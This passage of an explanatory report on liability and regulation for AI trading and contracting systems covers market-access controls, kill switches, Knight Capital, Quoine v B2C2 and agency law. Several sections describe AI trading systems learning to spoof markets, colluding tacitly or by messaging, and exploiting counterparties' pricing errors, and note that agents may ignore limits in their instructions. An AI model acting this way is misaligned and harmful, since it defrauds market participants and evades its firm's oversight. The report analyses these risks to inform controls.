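Collier told the Odd Lots podcast that by July 2026, 15 or 20 models that began as AI ideas had passed a human committee and been cleared to trade clients' assets (transcript in The Transcript Desk's *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*). Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery* had earlier reported several dozen approved AlphaGPT signals, but Collier did not name AlphaGPT, so the two counts may measure different things. He also said that Man Group never wants its only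 explanation for a trade to be that the AI did it.

That is possible when AI writes a trading rule and people approve it. The rule is ordinary code, so anyone with the same data can run it again and see why it bought or sold. People can't check an AI agent this way if it makes a new judgment on each trade. Ardwell's pension system could work either way, but Ardwell would find an approved rule much easier to defend.

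### The K1 case

In *Tyndaris v MMWWVWM*, the English courts nearly had to decide how much care a manager must take when AI makes the investment decisions. Tyndaris, an investment manager based in Monaco, ran an account that traded on signals from K1, a system developed by the Austrian company 42.cx. K1 scanned news and social media to judge investors' mood and predict the movement of US share prices.

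The client was MMWWVWM (VWM), the investment company of Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li Kin-kan. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), VWM wanted a fund that would trade without human intervention, to keep out emotion and bias. The account reached $2.5 billion. Drawing on court filings, Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019) reports that $250 million of this was Li's own cash and the rest was borrowed from Citigroup.

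Live trading began in late 2017 and soon lost money. On the morning of 14 February 2018, K1 placed an order for $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures, a bet that the index would rise. US inflation figures came out higher than expected and the index fell. A stop-loss, which closes a position once it has lost a set amount, kicked in at 1.4%. The account lost $20.5 million, about 8% of Li's cash, and the index recovered within hours.

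VWM demanded that trading stop. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, arguing that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. Accounts of how the stop-loss would be set conflicted. Li said he had been told that K1 would set it each day using deep learning. Raffaele Costa, who had sold him the strategy for Tyndaris, said he had told Li that people would set it. The founder of 42.cx said that K1 was never designed to set stop-losses and only measured sentiment.

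The court would have had to decide how K1 worked, what Tyndaris had said about it, how thoroughly Tyndaris had tested it, whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent professional manager, and how much human intervention was appropriate. The parties settled in May 2020 (Collyer Bristow, *How has AI impacted litigation?*, 2025), so no judge ruled on these questions.

A trial might not have produced a clear standard of care anyway. VWM's case was mainly about misrepresentation, which a judge could have decided by comparing K1 with the sales pitch. Human intervention was also an unusually awkward issue, because VWM had asked for none. If a Tyndaris employee had cancelled the order on 14 February, VWM would have been better off that day. But if the index had risen instead, VWM could have complained that Tyndaris had interfered with the strategy it was paying for. A manager in this position should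 agree with the client beforehand when people may override the system and who sets the stop-loss.

### Whether the existing duties are enough

The SEC, FINRA and the FCA all take the view that existing duties already cover AI, and there are good reasons for it. The firm owes the duties, so it doesn't matter that software cannot owe them. An adviser can breach an important part of the Advisers Act through negligence, so the SEC does not always have to prove intent. SEC staff already addressed automated advice in 2017, in guidance for "robo-advisers" that covered disclosure, suitability and compliance and did not require a person to approve each trade.

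AI may even make it easier to prove that some duties were met. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (August 2026) argues that simply preferring human managers is not the answer to the risks. A firm can enforce an AI trading system's limits in code, inspect its objectives and measure changes in its behaviour. A human manager can ignore a limit or invent a reason afterwards, and nobody can rerun their decision. This is a fair point about well-designed systems, but the objectives of an agent built on a language model may be hard to inspect.

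The opposing view is that the duties presuppose human judgement, and the wording of some rules supports it. The Advisers Act penalises a failure to supervise "another person" who breaks the law, and FINRA Rule 3110 is built around supervising a firm's "associated persons". Neither phrase describes software. The CFA Institute piece argues more broadly that firms have traditionally shown care by recording who approved a trade and why, whereas an AI system may make thousands of small decisions that nobody approved. Those decisions could slowly make a portfolio too concentrated without any single trade breaking a limit.

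Debevoise recommends that a qualified professional independently evaluate AI-generated advice before acting on it. A firm that follows this recommendation strictly cannot let the AI trade alone, but Debevoise also accepts that the opportunity may pass before a person can complete the evaluation.

The first view is right about who is responsible, but the second is right that the usual evidence of care will not always exist. The CFA Institute piece suggests a sensible way to reconcile them, which is to look for the reasonable basis in the system's design instead of in each trade. Ardwell would have to justify the limits it set, the tests it ran and its decision to let the system act alone, and then keep checking the portfolio as a whole. Robo-advisers already work in a similar way, but they usually follow fixed rules. It is uncertain how much more testing a court or regulator would expect of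 an agent that devises its own strategy.

The SEC has not answered that question. In February 2026 Brian Daly, who directs its investment management division, encouraged advisers to bring the division their ideas for using AI, according to Orrick (2026). Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue* reports that he suggested AI agents could answer investors' questions about fund documents and called the resulting liability questions "solvable". By October the SEC was telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

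InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reports that SEC examiners are asking firms how they train and supervise staff who use AI. But Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, found that few firms had adopted clear policies on human oversight.

Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins to explain the agency's view of AI agents that provide brokerage and investment advice. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that their concerns include the accountability of AI developers, who generally owe a saver no fiduciary duty unless they act as advisers themselves.

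## Controlling AI systems that trade in markets

The duties described so far protect Ardwell's customers. When the pension system trades, it can also harm people who have never dealt with Ardwell, by flooding an exchange with mistaken orders or distorting prices. Trading firms automated early, so regulators already have detailed rules for these risks.

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, which the UK kept after Brexit. RTS 6 covers investment firms that use algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides details such as an order's timing, price or size with little or no human involvement. That definition includes AI agents as well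 as simple programs. In the US, Ardwell's broker would have to apply the controls to Ardwell's orders. In the EU and the UK, Ardwell might have to comply with RTS 6 itself.

### The controls an order meets

Before an algorithm trades, RTS 6 requires the firm to test it away from the live market and check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways, including under stress. A person designated by senior management must authorise its release. The firm must then release it cautiously, with preset limits on measures such as the number of instruments it trades and the size of its positions. The market access rule is less specific about testing, but the SEC has read the rule's general requirement for reasonable controls to include the orderly release of new code.

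Once the system is live, each order must pass automatic checks before it reaches the exchange. Under the US market access rule, these checks must block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests an error. RTS 6 has similar checks and adds a "throttle", which disables a strategy after it has traded a set number of times until a member of staff turns it back on. The US rule also generally requires the broker to keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. This is a good principle for AI agents too. An agent may not follow a limit written into its instructions, so separate software that the agent cannot alter should block orders that exceed the limit.

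The next control is live monitoring. RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to watch the trading, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, on every exchange it uses, if something is badly wrong. In response to a 2017 question, ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, said that firms must be able to pull all their orders, but not necessarily through a single integrated system. A firm with several systems should therefore rehearse stopping them all.

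A kill switch cancels only unfilled orders. If an AI agent has already bought $1 billion of shares, the firm still owns them after using the switch, and selling them quickly may cost more than the original mistake.

After the trade, RTS 6 requires firms to reconcile their own records with those of brokers and exchanges, search for signs of market manipulation, and assess their systems every year. In the US, the broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

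### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software error that involved no AI. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how nearly all of these controls were missing or failed.

Knight had written new code for the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to.

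The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg, so orders reaching the eighth server activated the old function. Power Peg originally stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that kept count and did not retest the rest. The server therefore kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled.

Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its eventual loss works out to about $10.2 million for each of those 45 minutes.

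Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The total position reached $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit. The table shows estimates of how much a connected limit would have saved, assuming the position grew steadily and Knight lost the same 6.9% of whatever it had accumulated.

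| Hard limit on the total position | Time until trading stops | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

These figures are rough because trading was probably not steady. A $2 million limit might also have interrupted legitimate business, because the account held positions from other sources. But even a $1 billion limit would have avoided about 85% of the loss.

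Knight's staff had chances to catch the error. Its systems sent them 97 emails about it before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits, raise alarms or keep up with heavy trading. Engineers then looked for the fault while the system was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

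The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Such guidance is even more important for an AI system, because engineers may need weeks to find out why a model did something, if they can at all. Ardwell's procedure should be to disconnect first and investigate afterwards, and the person on duty should not need permission to disconnect.

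The earlier reviews had also been too narrow. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data in the live market, and it fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Its chief executive later certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the market access rule, but the rule required certification that the controls actually complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

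### Manipulation that nobody intended

Most of these limits concern size, price or volume, and a system can manipulate a market while staying within all of them. Suppose Ardwell's pension system is buying shares. It learns that if it first places large orders to sell, other traders expect the price to fall and lower their own prices. It then buys at the lower price and cancels the sell orders before anyone accepts them. This is a well-known form of manipulation called spoofing. Nobody at Ardwell asked for it, but the developer told the system to buy at low cost, and the system learned that spoofing lowered the cost.

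Whether Ardwell has broken the law depends heavily on where it happened.

| Rule | State of mind the authority must prove |
|---|---|
| US: manipulation under the SEC's Rule 10b-5 | Intent to deceive or manipulate; lower courts generally accept recklessness |
| US: spoofing in futures markets | Intent to cancel the order before anyone trades with it |
| US: manipulating the price of a commodity or future | Intent to create an artificial price |
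| EU and UK: civil market abuse through misleading signals or artificial prices | None |
| EU: criminal market manipulation | Intent, under the minimum standard that EU law sets for most member states |
| UK: criminal offence of creating a misleading impression | Intent to create the impression, together with a further dishonest or self-interested purpose |

To prove price manipulation in US commodity markets, the authority must show intent and also that the accused could influence the price, that the price was artificial and that the accused caused the artificial price. Software can leave excellent evidence on the last three points, but intent is harder to prove because a court looks for it in a person.

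In earlier cases, people designed the strategy. In 2015 a US jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing with a program that placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would work as decoys. If a learning system develops the same strategy by trial and error, no one will have given a programmer such instructions.

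The US authorities would then have to show what Ardwell's staff knew. If nobody had noticed the pattern, intent would be very hard to prove, although releasing a system after tests had shown it spoofing might be reckless. If a supervisor sees an alert, understands what the system is doing and leaves it running because it is profitable, the prosecutor can identify a person with a guilty mind. This gives a firm a reason not to look too closely, which is why separate duties to monitor trading are so important.

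Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK has kept, largely avoids this difficulty. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, and specifically mentions orders placed by algorithms. Ardwell could therefore be liable from the first misleading order. It would have a defence if it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator had formally accepted, but spoofing would not qualify.

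There is a good argument for requiring intent, because honest traders often cancel orders when prices move, and an outsider can mistake this for manipulation. A rule based on effects could punish firms for ordinary trading or discourage them from offering prices at all. But with a learning system, the intent requirement also protects a firm that has set a machine to find profitable strategies and not checked what it found. The European approach suits these systems better, provided that regulators treat an isolated pattern of cancelled orders as a reason to investigate and not as proof.

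US regulators can penalise a firm for missing controls without proving manipulation. The market access rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to ensure compliance with all regulatory requirements, including the bans on manipulation. In the Knight order, the SEC explained that a "willful" breach requires only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. This is much easier than proving manipulation, but the rule applies to the broker with market access. An investment adviser like Ardwell, whose AI system caused the problem, would answer under its own compliance duties.

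RTS 6 requires automated surveillance for manipulation, but alerts can arrive as late as the next trading day. A system that learns quickly could manipulate the market for hours before anyone receives an alert. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned of a more serious possibility, that models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

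Ardwell should therefore look for manipulation before release. It can run the system in a simulated market where other traders react to its orders, then check whether it profits from orders it cancels. Testing only on historical prices would miss this, because past prices cannot react to a new order. Ardwell could also remove the opportunity for manipulation by blocking the system from placing orders on both sides of the market at once, or by requiring it to leave large orders open for a minimum time unless the price moves sharply.

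### Learning not to compete

Trading systems may also learn to compete less aggressively with each other. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested this in a simulated market based on a generalised version of Albert Kyle's standard 1985 economic model. Kyle's model has one informed trader, while the generalised version has several speculators who know what an asset is worth, alongside others who trade for unrelated reasons. Every trade by the speculators moves the price and reveals some of what they know.

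An invented example shows why speculators would gain if they all bought less. Two of them know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If each buys 2,500 shares, the price rises by $5 and each makes $12,500. But either could make about $14,060 by buying 3,750 shares while the other stays at 2,500. If both compete, each ends up buying about 3,330 shares and making only about $11,110.

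Holding back is therefore better for both speculators, but each has a reason to cheat. If the other responds to cheating by competing fully for the next two rounds, the cheat gains about $1,560 once and then loses about $1,390 in each of those rounds, so cheating no longer pays. The rest of the market suffers when the speculators hold back, because the price reflects only half of the good news instead of two thirds.

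Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program estimates the value of each possible trade in each situation, combining the immediate profit with the discounted value of the situation that follows. It usually picks the trade with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, and it updates the estimate after each result. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, notes that it examines how the programs behave in an indefinitely repeated game once their learning has stabilized.

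Although the programs could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, they learned to trade cautiously and made more than they would have by competing. Dou and colleagues identified two ways this happened. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored information, the programs used the kind of punishment in the example. If a surprising price showed that a rival had traded too much, they responded by trading aggressively.

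In other conditions, the programs learned badly. If an aggressive trade lost money because of random price movements, the program lowered its estimate of that trade and stopped trying it, so it never corrected the low estimate. When it overrated a cautious trade, it kept using that trade and corrected the estimate. Over time, the programs eliminated too many aggressive trades, which the researchers call "over-pruning bias". Programs with the same bias can all end up trading cautiously without responding to each other.

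In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion, asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. He is largely right about the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires an agreement, and the main EU and UK prohibitions require an agreement or at least some coordination between firms. Buying fewer shares than you could is not manipulation either. The result is worrying because other investors would face less informative prices and find it harder to trade, possibly without anyone having broken a rule.

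The simulation is good evidence that such behaviour is possible but weak evidence that it is happening, because real markets have many more traders, new ones can enter when profits are high, and conditions change before a slow-learning algorithm settles on a strategy. The choice of algorithm also matters. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) looks at sellers setting prices, where Q-learning programs typically captured about 70% of the extra profit available to a monopoly. Programs using "no-regret" methods, which aim to do at least as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, ended up at competitive prices. However, earlier work cited in the paper found collusion in some cases where only one of the agents used a no-regret method.

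AI agents built on language models may also collude by talking to each other. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes simulated auctions in which direct communication made selling agents more likely to collude. Some models were more prone to collusion than others, and instructions about oversight or urgency changed how they behaved. A later section covers the related problem of AI systems coordinating prices when they negotiate contracts.

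High profits alone cannot show that trading systems are colluding, since a system may simply trade well. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) therefore looks at whether trading agents punish a rival that stops cooperating. A firm running several AI systems could test for this by forcing one to trade aggressively in a simulation and seeing how the others respond. It could not test its competitors' systems this way, and only a regulator could realistically require several firms to submit their models for a joint test.

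### When many firms' models react alike

AI systems can trade in the same way at the same time without any strategy to do so. Suppose 20 pension managers use AI systems built on the same model, and each holds $500 million of the same bonds. A news report leads each system to sell a tenth of its manager's bonds. Each $50 million sale passes every check, but together the sales put $1 billion of bonds on the market within seconds. The price drops, and systems that react to falling prices start selling too.

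The Bank of England's committee warned in the same 2025 report that if firms rely on a small number of similar models or data sources, they could take increasingly similar positions and then act alike under stress, making the shock worse. A flaw in a widely used model could also lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* adds that an exchange designed to cope with random mistakes may not cope when everyone makes the same one.

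These risks are not unique to AI. Human fund managers also copy each other, and older trading programs have made sharp falls worse. AI systems could make markets more varied if firms trained them on different data for different purposes. Regulators don't yet have good evidence on how similar the systems are. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, reported in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring such risks and faced gaps in the data.

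The controls in Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6 apply to each firm separately, so they cannot detect that 20 firms are about to make the same trade. Exchanges can pause trading to give people time to think, but only after prices have started to fall too fast. Regulators could do more beforehand by asking firms which models and data suppliers they use, and by testing several firms' systems on the same simulated crisis to see whether they all sell.

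Ardwell can only deal with its own part of the problem. It should ask its supplier how many other investors use the same model. It should also plan for a day when many of them want to sell what Ardwell is selling, by assuming a much lower price in its stress tests and keeping enough cash that it doesn't have to sell immediately.

### The CFTC's questions about AI agents

Agents that trade for individual users could make all of these problems harder to police. On 28 October 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives in the US, held a public forum on these agents. It was the first in a series of roundtables on new financial technology (CFTC, 2026).

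The CFTC's chair, Michael Selig, gave the example of a refrigerator that earns rewards by staking the cryptocurrency ether (locking it up to help run the network) and spends them on groceries. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he used the example to ask whether the developer should have to register, who is responsible for what the agent does, and how anyone would find out which customer it was trading for. Existing rules, he said, take it for granted that regulators know who is taking part in a market and in what financial role.

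Existing law covers some simple cases. If a customer connects an AI agent to an account with a futures broker, the law already requires the broker to know who the customer is. A company paid to advise people on trading futures generally has to register as a commodity trading adviser unless it is exempt. It is less clear what should happen when a developer sells a general-purpose agent that its owner later uses for trading, or when an agent holds crypto in a digital wallet and trades without a broker. In the second case, there may be no regulated firm that can check the customer's identity or apply limits before the trade.

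Selig also said that agents might give small traders and businesses the kind of risk management that only institutions can afford now. But he warned that agents could make unexpected choices when markets shift, trade in correlated ways if they are built on similar models, and complicate surveillance because of their speed.

The agenda for the CFTC's forum listed topics for discussion but proposed no new rule or policy change, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that Selig promised a "grounded" approach that would take account of the risks, and asked the industry for its views. On 3 December the CFTC proposed stronger protections for retail traders, but Newsroom America's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections*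 (2026) attributes the proposal to the growth in retail trading and does not mention AI agents.

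## When a contract made by an AI system binds the business that used it

Every trade on an exchange is a contract, but the exchange's rulebook usually settles when a trade stands and when the exchange can cancel it. Ardwell's contract system mostly works without such a rulebook. It swaps messages with suppliers, and some of those messages are offers and acceptances, which normally create a contract.

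If a deal goes wrong, people tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the contract is valid when nobody at Ardwell read it, whether the acceptance was Ardwell's act, and, if it was, whether Ardwell can get out of the contract because nobody there expected the result. The first two have had fairly clear answers in the US for about 25 years, and most of the difficulty is in the third.

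### The American statutes

The main US law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It applies when both parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their behaviour. UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts or responds without a person's review, but its official comments treat such a program as a tool.

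Under Section 14, two programs can form a valid contract with each other even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. A program can also form one with a person. Section 9 covers attribution, which means treating the system's act as the act of a particular person or company. An electronic message counts as Ardwell's if sending it was Ardwell's act, and a supplier can prove this in any way, for example by showing that the message came through Ardwell's secure login. According to the comments, a person's acts include those of the programs the person uses.

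Section 10 covers errors but gives Ardwell little help. If the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors in transmission and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. A person who makes a slip while dealing with someone else's program can do the same, if the program offered no chance to correct the slip and the person acts promptly and has not benefited from the deal. Neither rule covers a company whose own software chose a bad price, and section 10 leaves that case to the ordinary law of mistake.

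A US court will usually undo a contract for one party's mistake only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the deal, made the deal much worse for that party, and was not a risk the party had taken on. The party must also show that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. These rules apply only if someone held a false belief, so when software picks the price, a court first has to decide whose belief matters.

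The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 fills the gap in New York. Under section 101(h), a contract in interstate or foreign commerce is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Other law determines when an action is attributable, and E-SIGN has no rule for a program that picks the wrong price.

UETA's drafters assumed that programs would stay within their preset instructions, but their comments anticipated programs that learn from experience and invited courts to read the definition of an electronic agent to include them. Ardwell's negotiator is therefore probably an electronic agent, and its contracts are valid. The drafters did not settle who bears the risk of what such a program learns.

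### Articles 5, 7 and 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law is a text for countries to copy into their own legislation, and has no force until they do. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide explaining each article. The model law covers systems that behave unpredictably as well as those that always give the same output for the same input, so it clearly covers AI.

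Under Article 5, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed the system's actions. It can still refuse for other reasons. For example, if Ardwell and a supplier had agreed that a manager must approve every order, a court could refuse to enforce an order that lacked that approval.

Article 7 attributes an action according to the procedure the parties have agreed. If there is none, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose. The guide lists factors for identifying this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If a software company hosts Ardwell's negotiator on its own servers, the purchases are still Ardwell's, because Ardwell set the negotiator to work and gets the transformers. This is true even if the outcome was unexpected or Ardwell did not know what the system was doing.

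Attribution only identifies the person behind the action. Whether that person must then pay is a matter for other rules, and one of them could be Article 8. This article starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of its own system's output, then makes an exception. The other party cannot rely on the action if two conditions are both true:

1. The business using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
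2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the business did not expect it.

Article 8 is optional and appears in square brackets in the Model Law. Some drafters felt that existing contract law could deal with unexpected results and that a special rule might interfere with it. The article also fits poorly with the rest of the text, which is meant to avoid separate laws for contracts made by people and contracts made by machines. The drafters kept it for countries that wanted to add to their existing rules. The parties to a contract can also agree to exclude it.

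For now the choice is largely theoretical, because UNCITRAL has not recorded any country enacting the Model Law. UNCITRAL's (2026) table of enactments, dated 1 September 2026, has no column for the Model Law, and the enactments that UNCITRAL (2026) listed for 2025 all concerned older model laws. A country might have used the text without telling UNCITRAL, since the UN General Assembly only invites states to report. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another route, a model statute intended to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one. Slow uptake would not be surprising, but the precedent is encouraging, since UNCITRAL counts 88 countries with legislation based on or influenced by its 1996 model law on electronic commerce.

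### Quoine v B2C2

The leading case on mistakes by trading software is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. In 2005, Singapore's courts had released an online shop from having to sell printers for S$66 instead of S$3,854, because the human buyers knew that the price was an error. *Quoine* raised the question of what a buyer or seller "knows" when only programs are involved.

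Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that quoted prices for ether in bitcoin. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine stopped the software that brought in prices from other exchanges, and few orders were left on the platform. B2C2's program could no longer work out a market price, so it used a fallback price its programmer had set, 10 bitcoin for one ether, when one ether was worth about 0.04 bitcoin.

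Quoine's platform then treated some customers who had traded with borrowed money as short of collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the approximately 12 bitcoin the ether would have fetched at the market rate.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described completed trades as irreversible, so one of its main arguments was that the trades had never been valid contracts. It said the customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 must be taken to have known about the mistake.

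Four of the five judges rejected this. They reasoned that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input and did only what its programmer had told it to. The knowledge that mattered was therefore the programmer's, from writing the program until the trades took place. The majority asked whether the programmer had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the price, and had meant to take advantage of that. They found no such knowledge, because B2C2's programmer had set the price of 10 bitcoin to protect the firm in an abnormal market. They also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contract.

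Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, and Lord Mance did not think B2C2 should keep the money merely because no trader was watching.

The majority's test makes trades more certain, which is valuable on an exchange where other people may already have acted on the price. But it also strongly favours the party that gains. When B2C2's programmer saw the result, he could recognise that nobody would knowingly pay 250 times the market rate, without having predicted this particular breakdown.

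### Why the test suits learning systems badly

The majority could look to what the programmer knew because he had typed in the price of 10 bitcoin, but nobody types in the prices that Ardwell's AI negotiator offers. The developer's engineers trained the underlying model and may never have heard of Ardwell. An Ardwell buyer may have told the system only to get switchgear parts by March at a sensible price. A court looking for a person who knew that a particular offer would exploit a mistake will almost never find one.

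As with spoofing, a business can be better off not knowing what its system has learned. Suppose a supplier's system learns that other companies' software sometimes misplaces a decimal point, and that it can exploit these errors by quoting odd prices. The supplier then profits from mistakes that none of its staff know about. If a human salesperson knowingly did the same thing, the contracts might not be enforceable.

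The trial judge in *Quoine* limited his reasoning to deterministic programs and left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. When UNCITRAL considered a rule for this, one suggestion was to infer a party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation. The drafters dropped the idea because legal systems and situations vary so much, and left the question to judges.

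Inferring knowledge from the system's design would help in some cases. If the supplier had rewarded its system for every sale above the market price and never checked how it made them, a judge could reasonably treat the supplier as having accepted the risk that the system would exploit errors. Lord Mance's test is easier to apply because it doesn't require a judge to find a guilty programmer. Its weakness is that strange prices are sometimes genuine, and a court looking back may be too sure that a reasonable trader would have spotted the error.

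### Tool or agent?

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could buy a ticket and later claim a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

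The tribunal in *Moffatt* decided a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone relies on. The chatbot had not negotiated anything or changed the terms of the ticket, so the decision does not establish that companies must honour the deals their AI systems make, although people often cite it for that. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts.

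The tribunal didn't need to decide what the chatbot was in law. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), Deborah DeMott argues that an AI agent is a tool, "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and not the legal agent of either. DeMott wrote the American Law Institute's current restatement of US agency law, so her view is likely to carry weight with American judges. Mik reviews the article in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026).

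DeMott's argument relies on the requirements of an agency relationship. The principal and the agent must both be persons and must consent. The agent owes the principal loyalty, acts under the principal's control and may have to compensate the principal or outsiders for losses, so it needs assets. An AI agent cannot consent, owes no duties and owns nothing. DeMott warns that lawyers who borrow only the convenient parts of agency law could detach its terms from the detailed rules that give them meaning.

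DeMott does leave a role for apparent authority, which is authority that outsiders may reasonably believe exists because of what the principal has said or done. If Ardwell presents its negotiator to suppliers as able to place orders, it would be unfair to let Ardwell escape an order by revealing a private instruction that the supplier could not have seen. She thinks the doctrine could help a court hold a business responsible in such a case, even though the negotiator is not a person.

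Mik agrees that AI agents are tools but doubts that apparent authority adds much, because if the negotiator is Ardwell's tool, its acts are already Ardwell's. The doctrine also depends on the outsider seeing two entities, a representative and the business behind it. A customer using a shop's website may see only the shop, and the *Moffatt* tribunal likewise treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website. When two AI systems deal with each other, it is also unclear whose beliefs about authority a court should examine.

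Mik's argument is persuasive for a company's own website, but businesses will also meet AI agents that come from one company and claim to represent another. If a purchasing service sends Ardwell's supplier an order "on behalf of Ardwell", the supplier plainly sees two parties, the service and Ardwell, and what Ardwell has said about the service matters a great deal. The purchasing service is a company, so it can be Ardwell's agent in the ordinary legal sense while its software remains a tool.

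### The case for applying agency law anyway

The disadvantage of treating software as a tool is that every output becomes the user's act, however bizarre, and only the law of mistake limits the consequences. Agency law allows finer distinctions, because a principal is generally responsible only for acts within the representative's actual or apparent authority. If Ardwell had told its suppliers that the negotiator could commit it to no more than €500,000, a supplier could not rely on a larger order. A court using the tool approach would probably reach the same result, but less directly, by treating the notice as a warning that any larger order was a mistake.

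Agency law could also help with the problem of knowledge in *Quoine*. It generally treats a principal as knowing facts that its agent knows, if those facts matter to the agent's work. Suppose the supplier's AI system had read Ardwell's price list before accepting a wildly excessive offer. Under this rule, a court could treat the supplier as knowing the offer was a mistake, even though no employee had looked at it. DeMott suggests the rule could "simplify litigation" and reduce the advantage a company gets from an opaque system.

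Mik urges caution because the rule was designed for knowledge in human brains. A language model's "knowledge" is spread through billions of numbers and is hard to extract, yet a company might be treated as knowing all of it. That would be absurd for what the model learned in its general training, but a court could limit the rule to documents that the system demonstrably opened during the negotiation, which would be much more reasonable.

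Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* proposes applying agency law to AI and updating that law over time. But Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, find that computer scientists' idea of an agent only partly matches the legal one.

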